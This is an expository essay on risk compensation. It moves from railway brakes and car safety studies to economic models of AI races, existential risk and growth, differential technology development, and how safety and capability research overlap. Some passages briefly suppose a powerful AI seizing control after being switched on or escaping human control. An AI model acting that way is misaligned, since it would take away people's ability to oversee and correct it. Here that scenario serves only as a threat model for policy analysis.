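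Learning from accidents also requires someone who cares enough to investigate them. The historian Mark Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, describes surveys from about 1900 which found that only around half of all fatally injured American workers, or their families, received any compensation. The average payment was about half a year's wages. Employers therefore had little financial reason to learn from the many accidents that occurred.

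### The railway air brake

American railways were among the worst of these employers. To stop a train, the driver blew the whistle, and brakemen on top of the moving cars applied the brakes by hand. To couple two cars, a man stood between them. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993).

George Westinghouse patented a better brake in 1869. It used compressed air to press the brake blocks against the wheels of every car at once, and the driver controlled it from the engine. British officials tested several such brakes at Newark in England in 1875. *The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter of Charles Francis Adams's *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879), gives the results. With hand brakes, a train going at 47 miles an hour took 1,120 yards to stop. The official standard based on the best of the new brakes allowed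 a train at that speed about 250 yards.

A railway could use this improvement to make its trains safer, faster or heavier. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. Suppose a driver can see 250 yards ahead and must be able to stop within that distance. With hand brakes the train has to keep to about 22 miles an hour, but with the new ones it can go at 47. If it stays at 22, all the benefit goes to the passengers' safety. If it speeds up to 47, they arrive in less than half the time, but the driver has no more room for error than before. Railways could also run heavier trains, since stronger brakes can stop more weight.

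Another danger of early air brakes was that they worked by raising the pressure in a pipe that ran along the train, and failed if the pipe broke. Westinghouse solved this in 1872 by reversing the system so that air pressure held the brakes off. If a hose burst or the train broke in two, the pressure fell and the brakes came on automatically. Other designs also failed. In 1876 a train with a vacuum brake ran through the station at Jersey City, and its engine ended up in the river. Adams thought that a brake which worked ninety-nine times in a hundred made disaster certain because of "the fatal confidence it inspires".

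Railways fitted the air brake first where it attracted customers. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that by 1889, automatic air brakes were on 23,540 of the 25,665 American passenger cars but less than 8% of freight cars. Passengers wanted speed, and crashes that killed them made headlines. Freight cars were also harder to convert because companies constantly exchanged them, and the brake was of little use to one company unless the others fitted it too. Managers argued for years about what higher speeds would be worth. In hindsight, air brakes raised productivity much less than innovations such as steel rails did.

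The first national accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, showed how dangerous the work was. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in 1893, despite railways' objections to the cost. It required power brakes and automatic couplers by 1898, though regulators extended the deadline to 1900. Aldrich's figures for deaths per thousand American trainmen cover the period of this change. The line for other causes is the total death rate minus the rates for the two dangers that the new equipment addressed.

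| Cause of death | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls from cars, overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Between 1889 and 1901 the death rate from coupling and braking fell by 2.17 per thousand. The rate from other causes rose by 1.00, which cancelled nearly half the improvement. Those causes include collisions and derailments, so we would expect the effect of faster and heavier trains to appear there.

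But Aldrich does not attribute the rise to speed or weight, and there are other explanations. The economy was depressed in 1895 but booming in 1901, when railways employed about a third more trainmen. Many of them must have been new to the job, and Aldrich notes that new workers are more likely to get hurt. British trainmen were nearly twice as safe in 1901 as in 1889, so the American rise in other deaths was hardly inevitable. The figures are what we would expect if railways had used some of the added safety to run faster or heavier trains, but they can't prove that railways did so.

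The automatic coupler is a useful comparison because the safety it provides is hard to use up. Workers no longer have to stand between the cars to couple them, and running trains faster does not change that. According to McDonald's figures, coupling killed 310 trainmen in 1893 and 198 in 1908, although the number of trainmen had risen by 57%. Injuries fell from 8,753 to 3,116.

Time's *Air Brakes* describes how railways later ran longer and longer freight trains to save money. In a very long train, the front brakes took hold before the rear ones, and a nine-second delay could derail cars. Westinghouse came to think that better brakes were not enough. The Westinghouse Legacy's *Brakes and Collisions* recounts that in 1913, after an express ran past a stop signal in broad daylight and hit the train in front, he wrote to The New York Times calling for national standards and speed limits.

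By 1907 railways were the largest cause of violent death in the United States. They killed nearly twelve thousand people that year, according to the publisher's summary of Aldrich's *Death Rode the Rails*. Passengers were still fairly safe on any one journey, with about 22 deaths per billion miles travelled. The total was high because traffic was heavy and because the count included workers and people walking on or across the tracks. The historian John Williams-Searle, reviewing the book, says that public outrage over spectacular crashes pushed companies to protect passengers, while the "little accident" that killed one worker at a time went unnoticed. A 1908 law made it easier for railway workers to win compensation, and the cost of a death to a company rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. The death rate among railway employees declined steadily after 1910.

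### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means using added safety to go faster or do more, which gives back part of the safety gain. A hypothetical example shows how it can make a technology both safer and more harmful.

Suppose that drivers on a road cover 100 million miles a year and have 1,000 crashes, each of which does $10,000 of harm. The total is $10 million, or 10 cents a mile. Better brakes then halve the number of crashes per mile. Drivers respond by going faster, so the average harm per crash rises by 50%, to $15,000. Faster travel also attracts more traffic, and the distance driven rises by 60%, to 160 million miles a year. There are now 800 crashes a year, which do $12 million of harm. Harm per mile has fallen by 25%, to 7.5 cents, but total harm has risen by 20%.

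The brakes would have saved $5 million if nobody had changed their behaviour. Faster driving cancels half of that saving, so total harm exceeds its old level if traffic grows by more than a third. The brakes may still have been worthwhile, because people presumably value the 60 million extra miles, perhaps at far more than $2 million. But pedestrians share the harm from travel that benefits drivers.

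The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that something like this had happened on American roads. In the mid to late 1960s the federal government had made several safety features compulsory, including seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, and a dual braking system (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In *Effects of automobile safety regulation*, Peltzman tested this against data on deaths over time and concluded that drivers' responses had cancelled the benefit almost completely. He found that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. His longer account, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), described the finding about behaviour more cautiously, as evidence of "some increase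 in driver risk-taking".

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among people in crashes, whereas Peltzman had relied on trends in published figures and their relation to economic and other variables. With that method, if the equation omits something that made roads more dangerous in the late 1960s, its effect can look like a response to seat belts.

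Later tests mostly found less offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some offsetting, but the devices' engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Buckle up or slow down?* attempted a more detailed analysis that allowed for drivers' reactions, but its estimates were imprecise.

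So drivers on ordinary roads probably offset some of the added safety by driving less carefully, but usually much less than all of it. These studies do not support a single percentage because they use national or regional totals, which make it hard to separate changes in how people drive from everything else that changed in the same years.

Racing drivers seem to respond to added safety much more strongly than ordinary motorists. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* studied Formula One from 1963 to 1973, and estimated that the safety changes of those years left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. As the cars became safer, the drivers became more reckless. They reacted most to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them. Racing drivers have more to gain from risk than commuters, who only get home a few minutes earlier.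 Taking more risk may win a driver the race, and a driver who keeps the extra safety may lose to one who doesn't.

### Racing to build AI

Companies developing AI are also in a race, and some economists and political scientists have asked whether they would use up added safety in the same way. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this problem. In *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, imagines that researchers find a cheap way to make most AI systems do what people want and tell every company about it, but that the systems on the market a few years later are just as risky as before.

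Like the lamp designer, each company in the model chooses a point on a frontier between safety and performance. Suppose a company accepts a 10% chance of disaster to build a system with a performance of 100. A breakthrough then halves the risk at every level of performance. The company could stay at 100 and face a 5% risk, or raise performance to, say, 140, where the risk is 10% again. If its rivals are likely to choose 140, staying at 100 means falling behind.

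The breakthrough does more good if nobody can build anything close to 140. If performance can't go above 110 at a reasonable cost, for example, the company has to keep most of the added safety. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety research may help most when companies are reckless, because they are already pushing performance as far as it will go. Fairly careful companies have been holding back, so a small safety improvement may tempt them to go further. In the model, a breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

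Safety research is only one of the things that can become cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied the price of computing power, or compute, which developers can use either to improve performance or to make their systems safe. In their model:

performance = *B* × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

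Safety here is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. If a disaster occurs, the winner gets no prize and all developers suffer.

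Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when it is smaller. Suppose α and β are both a half, so that four times the compute gives twice the result. If a fall in price leads a developer to use four times as much compute for both safety and performance, its performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double the odds of safety, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. If θ is 0.5, odds of nine to one improve to nearly thirteen to one, and the chance of disaster falls from 10% to about 7%. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to about six to one, and the chance of disaster rises to nearly 14% despite the extra safety work.

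Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI, or whether it stays the same as systems improve. Jensen and colleagues mention one hopeful sign, a 2022 experiment in which, as language models grew, training them to be harmless and training them to be helpful brought similar gains. Those models were far weaker than today's.

The model also suggests that helping the more careful developer can make a disaster more likely. If a government halves the price of compute for a company that worries more than its rival about disaster, the rival may sacrifice safety to keep up, and the careful company may be unable to make up for this with its own spending on safety. In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues examined, it was better to subsidise the company that worried less about a disaster, because it then had a lead and was under less pressure, while its careful rival would not sacrifice as much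 safety to catch up. A large enough subsidy to either company makes a disaster very unlikely, since the other can no longer compete. This last result depends on a fixed prize for winning. A company that values better performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even without a rival.

Jensen and colleagues could not prove these results mathematically, so they solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and checked that each claim held in all of them. The developers in the model also choose only once and cannot leave the race.

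Other models change some of these assumptions. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) replaces the companies with two rival states and examines how their relative knowledge and hostility affect the risks they take. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues start from the fact that resources spent on speed are not available for safety, as the Harris School of Public Policy's *New research finds competition can make race artificial general intelligence less* explains. They found that dividing the industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). That paper also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies race forever if the shared risk is low, but not if it is high. If that model is right, safety work that reduces a technology's risk without removing it could start a race that fear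 had prevented.

Jensen and colleagues allow for developers who are wrong about how hard safety is to achieve, but they still assume that each one chooses the best strategy given what it believes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether real people in a simulated race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. Participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, and the experimenters varied the maximum risk to the participants themselves. As the title says, falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. People playing a game have much less at stake than an AI company does, and no engineers or regulators to restrain them. But if companies behave the same way, a safety method that everybody shares may not relieve the pressure to cut corners, because the same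 companies will still be behind.

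## Does faster technological growth raise or lower total risk?

Slowing down everywhere would not necessarily make the world safer, even though companies in a race take more risk when they hurry. Nuclear weapons already exist, for example, and would stay dangerous during a slowdown. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological growth usually makes an existential catastrophe less likely in the long run, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund.

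### Adding up the danger

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, a civilisation that has lasted until New Year's Day has a 0.5% chance of ending before the next one.

Cumulative risk, *X*, is the hazard rate added up over all time. If the hazard rate at time *t* is δ(*t*), then *X* is the area under its curve:

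*X* = ∫ δ(*t*) d*t*

chance of never suffering a catastrophe = e^(−*X*)

The exponential appears because survival means getting through every moment in turn. The chance of getting through a very short interval d*t* is 1 − δ d*t*, and the product of all these chances is e^(−*X*). *X* can be larger than one, so it is not a probability.

Suppose a dangerous stage has a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, lasts 100 years and then ends. Then *X* is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. This is higher than 50% because the risk in later years applies only if civilisation has survived the earlier ones.

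If the hazard rate never falls, *X* grows without limit. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving is 90% over a century, 37% over a thousand years, and less than one in 20,000 over ten thousand years. A civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep *X* finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural disasters because the fossil record and similar evidence suggest that these would cause human extinction less than once in 870,000 years.

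### Why speed can help

Now suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, *A*. A given level includes both dangerous knowledge, such as how to engineer a virus, and protective knowledge, such as how to make a vaccine quickly. Instead of asking how dangerous each year is, we can ask how dangerous each level is and how long people spend there. If technology advances at speed *v*, a small step d*A* takes d*A*/*v* years, so

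*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) × (1/*v*) d*A*

This is the same area as before, with the danger now added up level by level. Speed appears only in the denominator, so passing through any range of levels faster reduces the danger from that range without changing the danger from other levels. At double speed, the dangerous stage lasts 50 years instead of 100, *X* falls to 0.25, and the chance of survival rises from 61% to 78%.

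Stagnation is the worst choice under this assumption, because people then face the same hazard rate forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such setbacks happened often enough, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

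The argument gives no reason to expect that the danger will ever pass. If it never does, *X* is infinite and a catastrophe is certain, with or without a temporary acceleration. So someone who cares only about whether a catastrophe ever happens can favour acceleration without knowing which case is true. But if technology has so far made the world more dangerous, they are acting on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "blind hope".

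People who care most about the next few decades may reasonably oppose speeding up technology. Suppose that the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the next 50 years, 0.5% for the 100 years after that, and zero from then on. Doubling the speed of technological progress raises the chance of permanent survival from 58% to 76%. But it lowers the chance of surviving the next 50 years from 95% to 86%, because the more dangerous stage starts 25 years sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in slides for a January 2025 conference that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

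### When the danger comes from development

The danger discussed so far is state risk, which comes from having a technology for a period. Transition risk comes from the act of developing it. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That danger came entirely from doing the test, and would have been the same ten years later with the same knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he called transition risk "step risk".

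Suppose that the hazard rate is proportional to speed raised to a power *z*. Passing through a stage faster still takes less time, which cancels one power of speed, so the total danger from the stage is proportional to *v*^(*z* − 1). If *X* is 0.5 at normal speed, doubling the speed has these effects:

| *z* | *X* at double speed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | 0.25 | 78% |
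| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 2 | 1 | 37% |

When *z* is 1, each new experiment carries a fixed risk however soon the next one follows, just as pulling the trigger faster in Russian roulette doesn't change the risk of each pull. When *z* is 2, doubling the speed makes each experiment twice as dangerous, perhaps because developers have less time to learn from one before starting the next. If all risk were transition risk, the safest choice would be to stop experimenting for good.

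The real world contains both kinds. Suppose that at today's speed, state risk contributes 0.5 to *X* and transition risk contributes 0.125, with *z* equal to 2. If technology moves at *v* times today's speed,

*X* = 0.5/*v* + 0.125*v*

*X* is smallest at twice today's speed, where it is 0.5, down from 0.625 today. At four times today's speed, it returns to 0.625. If we swap the two numbers, so that transition risk is the larger, the safest speed is half of today's.

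The latest version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. But even if that rate is positive, it can be lower than the present one. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter that quotes the paper at length, overlooks this when it advises executives that slowing down does not reduce long-term risk. In the example with the numbers swapped, halving the speed reduces that risk a good deal.

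### How wealth could buy safety

The discussion so far has left out anything people might do to reduce the danger. Aschenbrenner's original idea was that growth would also make people more willing to pay for safety, because someone who is already rich gains little from consuming more but has a more comfortable life to lose. In the abstract of his draft, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity might be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on preventing that.

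The 2024 version has a simple model of this choice. Technology makes a certain amount of consumption possible, *A*. Society consumes a share *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky kinds of production or paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *k* is a constant. If *x* stays the same, better technology makes the world more dangerous. But β is larger than α, which means that a society could reduce the hazard rate by holding its consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety.

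A planner then chooses *x* to maximize people's expected welfare, giving future years less weight than the present. At first, people are too poor for safety to be worth any lost consumption, so *x* is 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality.

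Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard rate eventually shrinks exponentially and *X* is finite. If γ is 1 or less, people keep valuing extra consumption so highly that a catastrophe is eventually certain, even under the planner's best policy. Macroeconomic estimates of γ are often above 1, but they come from choices about things like saving, which are very different from choices about extinction.

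Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with a growth rate of 2% a year, a γ of 1.5 and a current hazard rate of 0.1% a year. In this example, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. This is not a forecast, because they chose some of the other values to make the curve easy to see. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 of a percentage point. That gain is small for such a huge acceleration, but it would matter enormously to anyone who counts all future generations.

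Safety in this example is also very expensive. In the long run, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but people let it grow by only 0.8% and sacrifice the rest for safety. The hazard rate still takes about 170 years to halve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore warn readers not to treat the paper as an argument against regulation. Growth helps partly because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

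The paper has changed substantially since 2020. In that year's draft, inventors chose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and Aschenbrenner concluded that even a short period of stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. By 2024, he and Trammell had replaced the inventors with technology that grows by itself and a planner who responds to it. They had also added transition risk, which they found faster growth could raise or lower. The December 2025 abstract lists technological solutions to danger as a benefit of growth separate from the willingness to pay for safety. Its claim about the safest growth rate is more careful than the draft's warning about stagnation.

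### Safety that follows the calendar

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample to their own result, safety improves with time instead of with technology. The hazard rate is *A* multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)², where the second factor represents policies and tools that improve every year at a rate nobody can speed up.

If technology grows slowly, as the square root of 1 + *t*, the hazard rate is 1/(1 + *t*)^1.5, which adds up to an *X* of 2 and a 14% chance of survival. If technology grows faster, as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard rate is 1/(1 + *t*)^0.5. It still falls, but so slowly that *X* is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

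Many supporters of a slowdown fear the situation in the counterexample. Treaties take years to negotiate, and no amount of computing power makes a slow side effect appear sooner. Safety research is a less clear case, because better technology may speed it up too. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that slowing AI development prolongs the danger from existing models and leaves the danger of each advance unchanged, so the extra time helps only if safety research produces protection during it.

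Waiting can also help people find out how dangerous a technology is. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that learns both by expanding a technology and by letting time pass. Expansion is irreversible in their model, so a firm that goes slowly keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows gets the best worst-case result by capping how fast the technology can grow and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The same holds if waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm. The cap need not be low, since a regulator who expects large benefits and little danger would set a high one.

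### How far to go and how much to spend

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how far to go with AI rather than how fast. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, people stop using the AI at some point and keep the higher consumption forever. Jones admits that he made up the risk figures.

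People should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. In the model, this happens when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption (10% growth divided by 1% risk). Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth about six years' consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on γ.

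| γ | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, people should stop at once for every value of γ in the table, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could still want opposite policies because one of them benefits much more from extra wealth. Jones adds that people in poor countries may be more willing to gamble than people in rich ones, since they have more to gain from higher consumption.

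Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in Jones's model, the speed of technological growth doesn't affect total risk, because each increase in consumption carries a fixed risk, as when *z* is 1.

Jones's caution weakens if AI also helps people live longer. An extra decade of life is worth far more to a rich person than a fourth television. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, and would gain 40 more from new cures, could accept up to an even chance of immediate death without lowering their life expectancy. In a more detailed version of the model, Jones finds that such gains can make large risks of extinction worth taking, even for people who give a lot of weight to the future.

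Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI and considers how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. He also compares AI with covid, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output.

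In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction is 1% over a decade, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's economic output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which by his formula would reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best share averaged more than 8%, and it was at least 1% in most cases. He gave no weight to future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for spending. But nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk, and if the effect is very small, the best amount to spend on a small risk may be nothing.

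### What if policy is far from ideal?

Even 1% of output would be nearly $300 billion a year in the United States alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks. They think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that also serves other purposes. But the gap is so large that it is hard to believe governments are following anything like the planner's policy.

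There is some evidence that people, like the planner, give safety more weight relative to growth as they get richer. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy asks whether science is still worthwhile when it can also create new dangers. He observes that standard economic models predict this shift toward safety, and he thinks the data fit. He also finds Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration intelligible, if counterintuitive. The argument is that faster growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, but shortens the time until people are rich enough to make safety a priority.

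But most evidence of this sort concerns dangers like pollution and accidents at work, which a single government can control. One reader of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early draft that Aschenbrenner posted online as leopold (2019), objected that rivalry between countries could keep the risk high however rich people became. Each country might value its own survival highly and still build dangerous weapons because its rival was building them. Rivalry between companies has a similar effect in the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

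Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), consider several ways AI could lead to extinction. Some are sudden, but in a more gradual one the hazard rate keeps rising with consumption. In one version of this scenario, it rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, and in another it rises towards a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner regard both assumptions as conservative. But the hazard rate never falls in either version, so extinction is eventually certain if consumption keeps growing.

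If the hazard rate keeps rising as an economy gets richer, faster growth improves the chance of reaching a given level of wealth but lowers the chance of surviving a given number of years. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every doubling of the economy. An economy that grows by 2% a year has an 86% chance of surviving until it is eight times as rich, while one that grows by 10% has a 97% chance, because it gets there in about 21 years instead of 104. But over a century, the slower economy has an 87% chance of survival and the faster one only 49%, because the faster one spends most of the century at levels of wealth where the hazard rate is much higher.

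Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result. They say a slowdown would reduce cumulative risk only if policy failed severely enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. It is fair to expect critics to show this, but a race between rival companies or countries could well cause such a failure.

### Is AI mostly a transition risk?

Another criticism is that the main result may barely apply to AI. Suppose a very powerful AI system either seizes control soon after its developers switch it on or turns out to be safe. The danger is then a transition risk, and moving through the stage faster doesn't reduce it.

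Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a partial answer. If development suddenly becomes more dangerous, their planner gives up more consumption for safety. Once the planner has started to do this, a brief acceleration reduces total risk if *z* is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), rather than only if it is below 1. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1.5, the limit rises to 5. This requires a very responsive planner and safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Their example is testing wastewater for new diseases, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work. Safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy doesn't have this advantage, and they say their model exaggerates the effect.

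A stronger reason for speed is that AI might help with other dangers. Suppose everything except AI adds up to a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and a safe and powerful AI would end it. Delaying AI by ten years then lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. If the transition to powerful AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the delay must bring that chance below about 9% to be worthwhile on these grounds. This calculation leaves out the cures and other benefits that people would miss in the meantime, as well as any danger from the AI systems already in use. But it suggests that supporters and opponents of a delay should argue mainly about how much ten more years of work would reduce the risk from AI.

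### Changing the order of inventions

People can choose which technologies to work on as well as how fast to develop them, but much of this reasoning is only about speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering germs may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research.

Bostrom proposed differential technology development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought it would be very hard to prevent a dangerous technology forever, because somebody would eventually develop it, but that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, he wanted defences against dangerous nanotechnology to be in place before many countries could build the weapons.

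Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and protection against it in 30, and that the hazard rate is 1% a year in between.

| Change | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 30 | 9.5% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |
| Only the dangerous technology goes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 30 | 18.1% |
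| Protection comes ten years sooner | Year 20 | Year 20 | 0% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is that doubling the speed of all technological development halves the unprotected period between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the arrival of protection against it. Speeding up only the dangerous technology by the same factor doubles that period, much as in their counterexample. Developing the protection earlier removes the danger without delaying anything, so it appeals to people who dislike both a general slowdown and a general acceleration.

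In a 2022 paper, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues extended the idea beyond defences against a dangerous technology to include changes that make the technology itself safer and substitutes that do the same job with less risk. Solar panels, for example, give people a reason not to build a coal plant, though they don't protect anyone from the smoke of one.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". He worried that AI might escape human control, and that a government or company might use this danger to justify taking too much power. So he favoured technologies that make it easier for people to defend themselves than to attack others, such as early detection of pandemics, more secure software and cleaner indoor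 air, which can be provided to everyone without deciding who the good people are.

Buterin did not think defence would necessarily be enough. In a follow-up in January 2025, he discussed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if a stronger measure proved necessary, a mechanism to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two. This would require the kind of central coordination he had hoped to avoid, though he wanted to limit how anyone could use the mechanism.

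The main difficulty with all these proposals is telling in advance which technologies will protect people. A program that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner fix them, but it also helps attackers exploit them. Researchers who want a vaccine ready before a virus evolves may have to study, or even make, the virus. A country with a defensive shield against nuclear missiles might be more willing to strike first, and its rival might build more missiles to get through the shield. The United States and the Soviet Union took these risks seriously enough to limit such shields by treaty in 1972.

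The problem is worst in basic science, where nobody knows what a discovery will make possible. In a 1955 passage that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann explained why he did not expect people to prohibit dangerous technologies, calling invention and development "hardly separable from underlying scientific inquiry".

Protective technologies are easier to tell from dangerous ones when they are close to the final product. It is hard to see how anyone could use an air filter or a wastewater test to cause a pandemic, and funding them does little harm even if a pandemic never comes. Slowing dangerous technologies requires more confidence than funding protective ones, because a mistaken ban can block research that would have led to protection.

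## Can AI safety work be separated from AI capability work?

Anyone who wants protective technology to arrive before dangerous technology has to be able to tell them apart. An air filter is easy to tell from a virus, but in AI the same research often makes a system both safer and more capable. For example, if a user asks an AI assistant to delete duplicate photos, a model that keeps the originals does less harm and is more useful than one that deletes them too. It would be hard to say which part of its training was for safety.

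### Training on human preferences

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A raw language model only continues the text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, a company shows people different answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. In a variant called constitutional AI, another language model compares the answers using a set of written principles.

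Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a technique from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users want. It also helped turn language models into popular products. Human raters compare two answers without scoring safety separately, and they usually prefer the one that is correct, clear and complete, so training on their choices rewards competence along with good behaviour.

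The two can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that companies use these methods to make models helpful, harmless and honest, and that these aims are sometimes at odds. For example, if a user wants to build a bomb, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful.

### How much do safety tests measure capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far safety and capability work overlap. They looked at benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and asked whether those meant to measure safety rank models differently from those that measure general ability.

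They started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which covered things like mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varied most between models:

capability score = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*₁₂

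Here each *b* is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. This single number, the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

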